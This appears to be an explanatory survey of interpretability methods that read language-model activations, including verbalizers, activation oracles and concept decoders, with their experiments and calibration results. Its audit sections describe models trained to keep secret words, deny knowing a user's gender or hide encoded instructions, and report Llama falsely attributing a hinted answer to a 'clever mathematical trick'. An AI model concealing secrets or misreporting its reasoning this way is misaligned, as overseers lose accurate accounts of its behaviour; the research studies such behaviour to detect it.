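GPT-4 can use a good explanation when it has one. Mills and colleagues checked this by having it predict a simple artificial model whose workings they knew. The divergence of its predictions fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague but true one and 0.16 with the model's actual weights. Ten human predictors also did no better overall with explanations than without, although the models' own accounts of their reasoning helped them with questions about hiring.

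The control in this experiment is hard to beat, because a predictor can already learn a lot from ten answers to similar questions. A faithful explanation of one answer may also be too narrow to help predict the next. A failure on ALMANACS therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Success wouldn't prove that it is faithful either, since an accurate summary of a model's habits would help with prediction without describing how the model works.

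### Training on measured outcomes

The explainers so far had no training for the job. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to give explanations that they could compare with the results of experiments. The explainer is a separately trained copy of the studied model or of a different model, and the studied model itself stays fixed. They tested explanations of three things:

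- **Features.** The explainer receives a direction from the studied model's activations and describes the inputs that activate it.
- **Patched activations.** The studied model reads "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations copied from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer will change, and to what.
- **Removed hints.** The studied model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint.

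The labels for patching and hints come from interventions in which Li, Guo and colleagues made the change and recorded the new answer. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions, so they have all the problems of the methods above. When Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest possible mark, they attributed 43.5% to poor labels and about 27% to unexplained errors by the explainer. The explainer's descriptions also had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3, out of a perfect 100).

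Their main hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. This differs from privileged information, which concerns facts that prompting cannot reveal. The table shows how well various explainers described Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows agreement with the labels for features that were not in the training data. The second gives simulation scores for descriptions of whole activations, which none of the explainers had trained on.

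| Explainer | Features: agreement with labels | Whole activations: simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (its chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

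Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable than the 8B model but explained it less well. The two models have activations of different lengths, so the 70B model needs an extra layer to convert the 8B model's activations into its own format. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained that layer beforehand to match the two models' activations, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. This suggests that much of its difficulty came from reading an unfamiliar format.

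The close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations are very similar to its own, did about as well as the model itself. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B as the studied model, its chat version explained it much better than Gemma itself did (57.1 against 43.5). Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than being the same model. Similarity also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own, lower final score.

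### What a copy already knows

On the tasks with measured outcomes, models again explained themselves better than other models did. Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how removing a hint would affect its own answers in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen's answers in 58.1%. For Llama's answers, Llama was right in 63.8% of cases and Qwen in 56.7%. Before training, Qwen predicted its own answers correctly only 8.9% of the time and almost never predicted that removing a hint would change them.

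In this task, the explainer is given only the question and the hint, not the studied model's activations. A copy of the studied model has an advantage because it can generate its own answer without the hint, and the studied model will probably answer the same way. This is a form of access to the studied model, but it is closer to rerunning the model than to observing it.

The patching task supplies an activation, and Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers without it. The figures are percentages of predictions that were exactly right.

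| Studied model | Copy, with the activation | Copy, without the activation | Other model, with the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Without the activation, the copies scored only about four points lower and still beat the other model, which had it. More than half of each copy's lead therefore did not depend on the activation. The prompt lists the possible answers and states where the patch goes, so an explainer can often predict the outcome from the text and from information it has about its own behaviour. Without the no-activation baseline, the 64.0% score would have looked like evidence that the explainer had read the activation.

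The experiments give little support to the rule that a module should be simpler than the model it studies. The best explainers had as many parameters as the studied model and were just as opaque. But the much larger 70B model did worse, so greater capability didn't help. No explainer had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how a small language model would do. The simplest method, looking up the label of the most similar training feature, beat Qwen and the 70B model on whole activations but lost to the copy.

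One argument for keeping a module simple is that its findings must then come from the studied model. That argument applies here because researchers can't tell from a copy's accuracy alone whether it used the activation. But they can find out by removing the activation, without making the explainer smaller.

The other argument, that an opaque module would need its own explainer, is weaker when anyone can run the intervention and compare the result with the prediction. But in those cases the module mainly saves time, since the experiment would give the answer anyway. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend checking the module's explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

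## Verbalizers tested on facts only the studied model knows

A verbalizer may use its own knowledge to answer a question about the world correctly, much as copies of a studied model could often predict the effects of patching without the activation. Li and colleagues tested for this in their study of privileged information by teaching one model facts that the other lacked.

### From an activation to text

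The simplest verbalizer is the studied model itself, with no further training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run the model on a source prompt and store the activation of one token at one layer. They then run the model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about x", and overwrite the activation of "x" with the stored one. The text the model then generates is the reading of the stored activation.

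Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations from Vicuna 13B, an open model, at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched them into a separate prompt. The output described a country in the United Kingdom when the activations came from the first two layers, a royal title when they came from layer 4, and Diana herself, with the dates 1961–1997, when they came from layer 6. The model seems to combine the last word of the name with the earlier words over several layers. But the dates may not have been in the activation. Patching keeps out the rest of the source prompt, but the researchers acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information of their own.

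Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the activation in the place of a message and ask the model to repeat or summarise the message. They also score how much each word of the output depends on the activation:

relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If a verbalizer outputs "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have supplied only "Mount Everest", and the rest may be what the verbalizer usually writes after that name. The score can detect this, but it can't detect when the activation triggers the verbalizer's own knowledge. For example, the activation may only identify a person, and the verbalizer may add where that person comes from.

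Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. In a typical example, the studied model is told to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer has to answer a question about the assistant's tone. Researchers take the activations of many tokens from a middle layer of the studied model and insert them together at the verbalizer's first layer.

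Early tests of these methods used facts that both models had already learned. In Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched activations from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, back into GPT-J. They got the right chief executive for a company 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe. The scoring favored Patchscopes, because an answer counted if patching into any layer produced it, while the probe had one guess. They tested only facts that GPT-J stated correctly when it continued a plain text prompt. This ensured that the model had learned each fact, but it also means that GPT-J would have scored 100% with that prompt and no patched activation.

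### The same questions without the activation

Li and colleagues measured this baseline on six of the same question types. The studied model reads a fragment such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer has to complete "The official currency of x". A response counts as correct if the right answer appears in its first 20 tokens. For the baseline, a model gets the fragment and the question as ordinary text. All three methods use Llama 3.1 8B.

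| Question | Text alone | Trained verbalizer (LatentQA) | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With Ministral 8B, another open model, text alone did better than either verbalizer (0.68, against 0.61 for the trained one and 0.27 for Patchscopes).

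The trained verbalizer must have used the activations, since it was not given the text. But to name the currency, it only had to find New Zealand in them, because it could already link New Zealand to dollars. The test can therefore show that an activation still identifies the input, but not that the studied model added any information to it.

On the two questions about athletes, the trained verbalizer did significantly better than text alone. It may have used information the studied model had computed, or its answers may just have been more concise. LatentQA training teaches short answers, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it answers.

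The Patchscopes average is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel. Both averages already allow 32 attempts per question, one for each layer of the verbalizer.

### Recovering the text first

A verbalizer could reach these scores by text inversion, that is, by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text. To test how well this method scores alone, Li and colleagues split it into two steps. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations at layer 15. A second model, with no access to the activations, then answered the question from the rebuilt text.

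Texts rebuilt from the activations of every token were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 for overlap with the original. Answers based on them averaged 0.64, against 0.61 for the trained verbalizer on the same layer. A single activation preserved much less. The best inverter scored only 13 for overlap, and turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on such texts still averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes scored 0.1 when it used that layer and only one target layer, and 0.38 when it could try all of them.

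When both methods used a single layer, inversion did better on average, but the trained verbalizer stayed ahead on both questions about athletes. Li and colleagues' claim that inversion always did better therefore holds only for the averages. The experiment shows that text inversion could explain most of the scores, but it doesn't show that verbalizers work this way internally.

A later method, from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), uses the two steps on purpose. The verbalizer reconstructs text, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers questions from that text. This at least makes clear that the answers are about the input, and the paper also scores them against the input.

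### Invented people

To test verbalizers on facts they could not already have learned, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and trained the studied model on these texts. They then gave it the prompt "My name is", followed by a name, and asked a verbalizer that had not been trained on the texts for one of the six facts.

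The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the ordinary one, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the facts, so he comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, so Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays Zephyrball. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama.

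| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Text alone | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary | Trained verbalizer | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text alone | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
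| Shuffled | Trained verbalizer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the ordinary version, the trained verbalizer named the right country twice as often as a model given only the text. With Ministral, the scores were 100% and 3%. These differences are weak evidence that the verbalizer read the country from the activation. Any language model can guess Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz, and Ministral scored badly on text alone mainly because it refused to answer or chatted past the 20-token limit.

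The shuffled version makes the name useless as a clue, and the trained verbalizer's score for countries fell to 3%. Li and colleagues then scored the same kind of answers against the facts of the ordinary version, and 94% matched. For example, when the studied model had learned that Aziz was French, the verbalizer still usually gave the country that suited the name.

In the shuffled version, a verbalizer can still be right by luck if it gives common answers, which is probably why Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. To check, Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from a model given no activations and counted the question as correct if any of them was right. This scored 0.19 on both topics. The fantasy version removes such luck, since no model would come up with Zephyrball by chance, and neither verbalizer answered any of its questions correctly. The studied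 model had learned the fantasy facts, though. When prompted directly, it answered correctly for 86% of the countries and 50% of the board games, while a Llama not trained on those facts got none right.

### When only the verbalizer has the facts

A verbalizer may score zero because it cannot produce words it has never seen. Li and colleagues therefore made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per question, and trained a verbalizer on 160 of them. On the other 40, whom only the studied model had learned about, Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and the LatentQA-trained verbalizer averaged 0.24.

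A further experiment reversed the test. The verbalizer kept its fantasy training, but the studied model was an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on facts about these people. Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and the trained verbalizer 0.27. Nothing in the studied model connected the names with the facts, so the verbalizers must have supplied them.

These averages are not directly comparable, because the reversed test used people the verbalizer had learned about. Guessing also inflates all of them. With ten possible answers, a single guess is right about 10% of the time, and Patchscopes has 32 attempts. In the reversed test, however, even a correct guess is a failure. A verbalizer that names a made-up dish as someone's favourite is confabulating, because the studied model has never encountered that dish.

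The usual remedies for probes, limiting a module's size or measuring its selectivity, don't help here because a verbalizer already has its knowledge before it is given any labelled activations. Patchscopes involves no training on activations, so it adds no capacity to limit, yet its output still included facts that the studied model lacked. The relevant question is therefore how the verbalizer's existing knowledge differs from the studied model's.

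In the shuffled version of PersonaQA, the studied model learns the arbitrary labels and the module does not, so a high score would be good evidence that the module is reading them from the studied model rather than having memorised them.

A verbalizer's answer can also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues gave the trained verbalizer activations from the text about the New Zealand coin and a prompt asserting that the official currency must be the shekel. The verbalizer's answer was that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". When the prompt suggested the forint more tentatively, the verbalizer gave the correct answer, that New Zealand uses the New Zealand dollar.

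### What the failures leave open

The verbalizers may have failed on the fantasy facts because the activations didn't contain them. The prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require the studied model to recall a favourite sport, and the activations came from the first half of its layers. If the model retrieves the sport only when asked about it, even a perfect verbalizer couldn't find it in these activations. The shuffled results have a similar possible explanation. The studied model started as an ordinary Llama and may still associate the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, in which case "Pakistan" could be an accurate reading of an activation that lacks the newer fact.

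A good probe could determine whether the activations contained the facts. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the larger fantasy dataset, but it averaged only 0.25, about the same as the trained verbalizer and less than Patchscopes. They think the probe's correct answers more likely came from the activations than from the probe itself. But such a low score doesn't show that most of the facts were available, and the probe may have missed some that were, because it had only 160 people to learn from.

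*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a clearer case, using a small model trained to keep its context readable in its activations. Of the words a verbalizer said were in the context, 44–63% actually were. For a probe on the same activations, set to find as many of the context's words as the verbalizer did, the figure was about 80%. The activations therefore contained information that the verbalizer failed to convey.

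Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reran the shuffled test with their own dataset of 100 people and verbalizers trained on a wider range of tasks. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it. Often only three to five people shared an answer, so a single guess would be right roughly 3–5% of the time, and the verbalizers were probably getting some information from the studied models. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but more varied training made no measurable difference. After learning the new facts, the studied models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model that has learned facts this narrowly may not represent them every time it reads a person's name.

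A verbalizer can also fail because the setup is broken. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its LatentQA baseline did not work with the released code and checkpoint. The paper omits the baseline because a broken setup would have looked the same as the failure it was meant to demonstrate. Untrained patching ran, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition, and success depended on the wording of the prompt. A question about a document's topic produced the answer that the document was empty, while a prompt to continue a scientific abstract elicited some of the topic. Li and colleagues did get the LatentQA code to work, and their results matched the original paper's.

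All the studied models had about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Most tests were questions with short factual answers. In one exception, the verbalizer had to describe a person at each of ten layers. An ordinary Llama used as the verbalizer was right in 1–3% of cases, whether or not the studied model had learned the shuffled facts. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 19–35%. The results table omits the case where only the verbalizer had learned them, which would have shown how much the activations contributed.

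Recalled facts also differ from the states that auditors most want to detect. A model learns someone's favourite sport in training, but it has to work out from the prompt whether it is being tested. A verbalizer might report one kind of information well and the other badly.

### Questions with two answers

The experiments suggest a general design. Suppose a verbalizer correctly reads the studied model's answer from the activation with probability r, and otherwise gives its own answer, which matches the studied model's with probability q. Then

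accuracy = r + (1 − r) × q

Here q is the score a verbalizer would get without reading any answers from the activation. If q is 0.9, reading half the answers raises the score only to 0.95, but if q is 0.02, it raises the score to 0.51. A good test therefore needs questions on which the verbalizer and the studied model would give different answers. Giving the studied model's answer is then evidence that the verbalizer read the activation, while giving its own is evidence that it ignored the activation or could not use it.

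Researchers don't always have to plant such facts. Li and colleagues suggest using events from after the verbalizer's training ended. They also suggest collecting inputs to which the studied model and the verbalizer respond differently, then checking whether the studied model's activation changes the verbalizer's answer.

A verbalizer from a different model family would make disagreements easier to find, but it has to read activations in an unfamiliar format. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged 0.08 on the questions about topics such as currencies and athletes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results from training a small adapter for each studied model to convert its activations into a form the verbalizer can use. This approach was competitive with models that explained themselves across classification, fact retrieval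 and summaries.

A stricter version of the design gives several studied models the same text. If the models differ in a fact that the text doesn't contain, neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain why the verbalizer's answers correctly differ between them. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They made three versions of each of four base models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers were trained only on the base models.

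Torrielli and colleagues gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained any of the secret words. When the verbalizer read activations from the prompts, it named the right word at 12–25% of positions and one of the other words at no more than 2.8%. It must therefore have read something specific to each model.

Testing on secret-keeping models may be easier than testing on PersonaQA. A secret-keeping model's extra training is all about one word, and Karvonen and colleagues discuss researchers' concern that such narrow training leaves unusually readable traces in the activations. A model trained on PersonaQA learns hundreds of facts about 72 people, and may not represent a particular fact until somebody asks about it.

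## Activation oracles and their confidence

Karvonen and colleagues also used secret-keeping models to test activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer free-form questions. Earlier researchers had trained each verbalizer on one kind of question, such as questions about a model's instructions. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on several kinds to see whether it could answer questions unlike any in its training.

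### Training on many tasks

An oracle starts as a copy of the studied model. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation from the studied model at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the studied model, and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives v's direction but not its original length. Pan and colleagues had overwritten h instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the same layer, the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

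The training set has about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about a model's instructions, from the LatentQA data
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or just after the text that the activations came from

The prediction exercises need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from ordinary text.

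Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures across 12 combinations of model and test. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of them and was within the margin of error in the other two. Because a broader mixture also has more examples, they separated the two effects on Qwen3-8B. With 400,000 examples each, a mixture with the prediction exercises beat one without them on most tests, and a million examples did better still. Breadth also made training less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step). An oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 91% on one test with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

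### Four audits

The oracles trained only on activations from original models. Karvonen and colleagues then used them to audit retrained versions with planted secrets.

Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a different secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that reads a model's internals. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all twenty versions and could be right at most 5% of the time.

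Other versions of Gemma had learned the user's gender in training and denied having this information. A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle beat the other methods that read model internals on both tasks, scoring 59% against 52% on the hidden instruction. But prompting alone extracted the instruction more often than the oracle did.

For the fourth audit, Karvonen and colleagues trained six models partly on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between a retrained model's activations and the original's on a harmless request for a joke. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions, along with conversations with both models, to work out what the training had been about. It averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means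 the agent identified the subject but did not work out that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

These results show that oracles can read facts that appear nowhere in the prompt. But most of the answers about the secret word were wrong, and oracles are not trained to express doubt. In a post about the method, Anthropic warns that an oracle may infer something the studied model has not, such as that a user is Irish.

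### Vague answers and recovered text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released Qwen3 oracles on questions closer to those a safety auditor would ask. About half of the free-text answers were too general to check. For example, "The model is reasoning about a maths problem" would be true of thousands of activations, so it tells an auditor almost nothing about the one being examined. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details.

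Jakkli and colleagues then designed three tasks that an oracle can't solve by recovering nearby text. The first was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the studied model had written any of it. The oracles gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. The second was to recognise when the model had changed its conclusion to suit the user without mentioning the user in its reasoning. In the third, a logic puzzle lacked a necessary fact, and the oracle had to identify what was confusing the model. The oracles were at or near chance on all three.

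The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. But when Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords close to the activations. This is expected, because 60% of the training examples reward an oracle for predicting neighbouring text. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle, itself a Qwen model, answered mostly from its own knowledge.

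Oracles did detect slight steering before its effects appeared in the text, and they could often choose the right reason from a list. Jakkli and colleagues think the faults are fixable. They recommend that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

Some of the poor results may come from the scoring. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that Qwen oracles often answer "No" whatever the question. In their version of the test for reasoning that bends to the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time. But ranking the cases by how much more probability it gave to "Yes" than to "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83, so its probabilities contained a usable signal that its one-word answers did not show. To use it, an auditor needs a different cut-off between yes and no, and finding a good one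 requires labelled cases.

### AObench

Bauer and colleagues also built AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles. One test uses activations from identical words in different contexts to check whether the oracle's answers differ as they should. An oracle that only recovered those words would fail. In other tests, the oracle must give the answer a model would give if someone stopped its reasoning halfway, or supply a fact missing from a puzzle. Two tests score the oracle's descriptions for vagueness and invented details.

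Bauer and colleagues suspected that the LatentQA data encourages vagueness and guessing, because many of its answers are hard to find in the activations. To build a replacement, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The text of the first part should not reveal the answer, but its activations plausibly could. For example, the question might be which method the model is about to try.

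This change alone raised the AObench score, which is adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.310. Replacing web text in the prediction exercises with the studied model's own writing, alone, raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. Bauer and colleagues also used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added activations. With all four changes, the score was 0.435. The score for avoiding false details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

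Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Language models grade the open-ended answers, and the researchers found them unreliable at this. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

They also ran a stricter no-activation baseline, training a model on the same tasks but giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle, though they consider this early result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If further tests confirmed it, an auditor who already has the transcript would gain little from using an oracle as a monitor. That still wouldn't show that oracles ignore activations, because a copy of the studied model can recompute them as it reads the text.

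### What calibration measures

An oracle that is often wrong can still be useful if an auditor can tell which answers to trust. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if it appeared at least eight times. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. The filter discarded roughly 60% of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones.

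Agreement of this kind can serve as a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers. It gives 50 of them with 90% confidence, and 30 of those are right. It gives the other 50 with 30% confidence, and 10 are right. Accuracy is 60% in the first group and 20% in the second, so

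ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.20

An auditor who acted on every answer with 90% confidence would expect five mistakes and make twenty.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless for choosing between answers. The oracle is right 40 times in 100, so giving every answer a confidence of 40% would bring the ECE to zero without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.71 for the original scores and 0.5 for the constant score. Relabelling 90% as 60% and 30% as 20% would also bring the ECE to zero, but would leave the AUROC at 0.71.

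### Five sources of confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to get a confidence score. They used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 questions per method and oracle:

- Answer probability: the probability the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- Agreement: the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word.
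- Stated number: the oracle's written reply when asked how confident it is from 0 to 100.
- Label probability: the probability the oracle gives to "very high" when it must choose among five confidence labels.
- Forced choice: the probability of each of the 20 candidate words, rescaled to add up to 1. The top word is the answer.

Each cell below gives the ECE, where lower is better, and then the AUROC, where higher is better.

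| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Stated number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Label probability | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
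| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the Qwen oracle stated 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while agreement gave 75% for the correct one and 10% for the incorrect one. The most likely confidence label was also "very high" nearly every time, but the probability of that label varied with whether the answer was right.

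Forced choice is best when an auditor can list the possible answers. It had the highest AUROC on every oracle, and at least 90% of the answers in its more confident half were right. It also raised accuracy from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. Almost all the wrong free-text answers were outside the list of 20 words, and many were words such as "secret" or "password". In 32–48% of those cases, forced choice found the right word, compared with 5% for a random pick from the list. The oracles had therefore extracted more from the activations than their written answers showed.

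Without a list, the best method depends on whether the auditor has labelled examples. If the auditor has none, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among sampled answers, with the temperature, which controls how random the samples are, left at 1. This method's worst ECE across the four oracles was 0.177, lower than the worst of any other free-text method. With five labelled secret words, an auditor can choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on those words. With more labels, rescaling the answer probability works about as well and needs one answer instead of twenty.

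But rescaling worked much less well on new secrets. On Qwen3-8B, one standard method reduced the ECE of the answer probability to 0.018 when the same 20 words were used for both fitting and testing. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was 0.128. An auditor looking for an unknown secret also has to use the method on words it wasn't fitted on. Some secrets are also much harder to read than others. With the agreement method, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time, so a confidence that is right on average can be badly wrong for a particular secret.

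The choice of layer can matter even more. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through the studied model, and several times more often when given activations from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who tried only the middle layer might conclude that the model had no secret.

Agreement is also easy to count when answers are one word, but with longer answers someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Samples can agree because the oracle is repeating its own prior knowledge, as when the verbalizer kept naming the country that a person's name suggested. The secret-word task can't reveal this problem, because the oracle has no prior knowledge of the secret word.

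### Sixteen concepts at a time

A confidence score gives an auditor no way to see where an answer came from. One way to make that visible is to restrict what passes from the studied model to the module. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this with a module in two parts. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 that score highest. A decoder, which is a language model as large as the studied one, receives only those concepts and a question:

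a′ = W₂ · Top16(W₁a + b)

Here a is the activation, W₁ and b compute a score for each concept, Top16 sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W₂ turns the result into an input for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to the answer. Steinhardt (2025) writes in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that this bottleneck is meant to keep the answers grounded in the studied model's representations.

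The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The studied model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read 32 tokens, the encoder compressed the activations of the last 16, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens of the text. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user. With enough training text, the decoder did about as well on new user attributes as a LatentQA verbalizer that received whole activations.

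They also gave Llama questions such as "What is the 9,950th prime?" with a hint containing the answer, described as a top-secret shortcut. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to respond that it had used a clever mathematical trick. Outputs from the decoder and the LatentQA verbalizer revealed the hint far more often than Llama's responses did. But both modules read activations from the user's message, which contained the hint, so they could have recovered it without detecting that Llama used it.

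A cleaner test added a vector for one of 58 concepts to Llama's activations while Llama processed only the text "Hi." The decoder named the added concept much more often than the LatentQA verbalizer or Llama itself did. The text gave no clue to the concept, so text inversion could not have helped the decoder identify it.

The bottleneck can also lose information. When a harmful request was hidden in a word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the request, even though it had trained with the bottleneck.

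An auditor can compare each answer with the concepts behind it. Llama usually explains its refusals of harmful requests by citing the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 such requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too. The match is evidence that the decoder drew on something in its input, but not that Llama refuses for legal reasons.

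The evidence is better in the case of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of them. Earlier research found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which is evidence that dates affect the answer.

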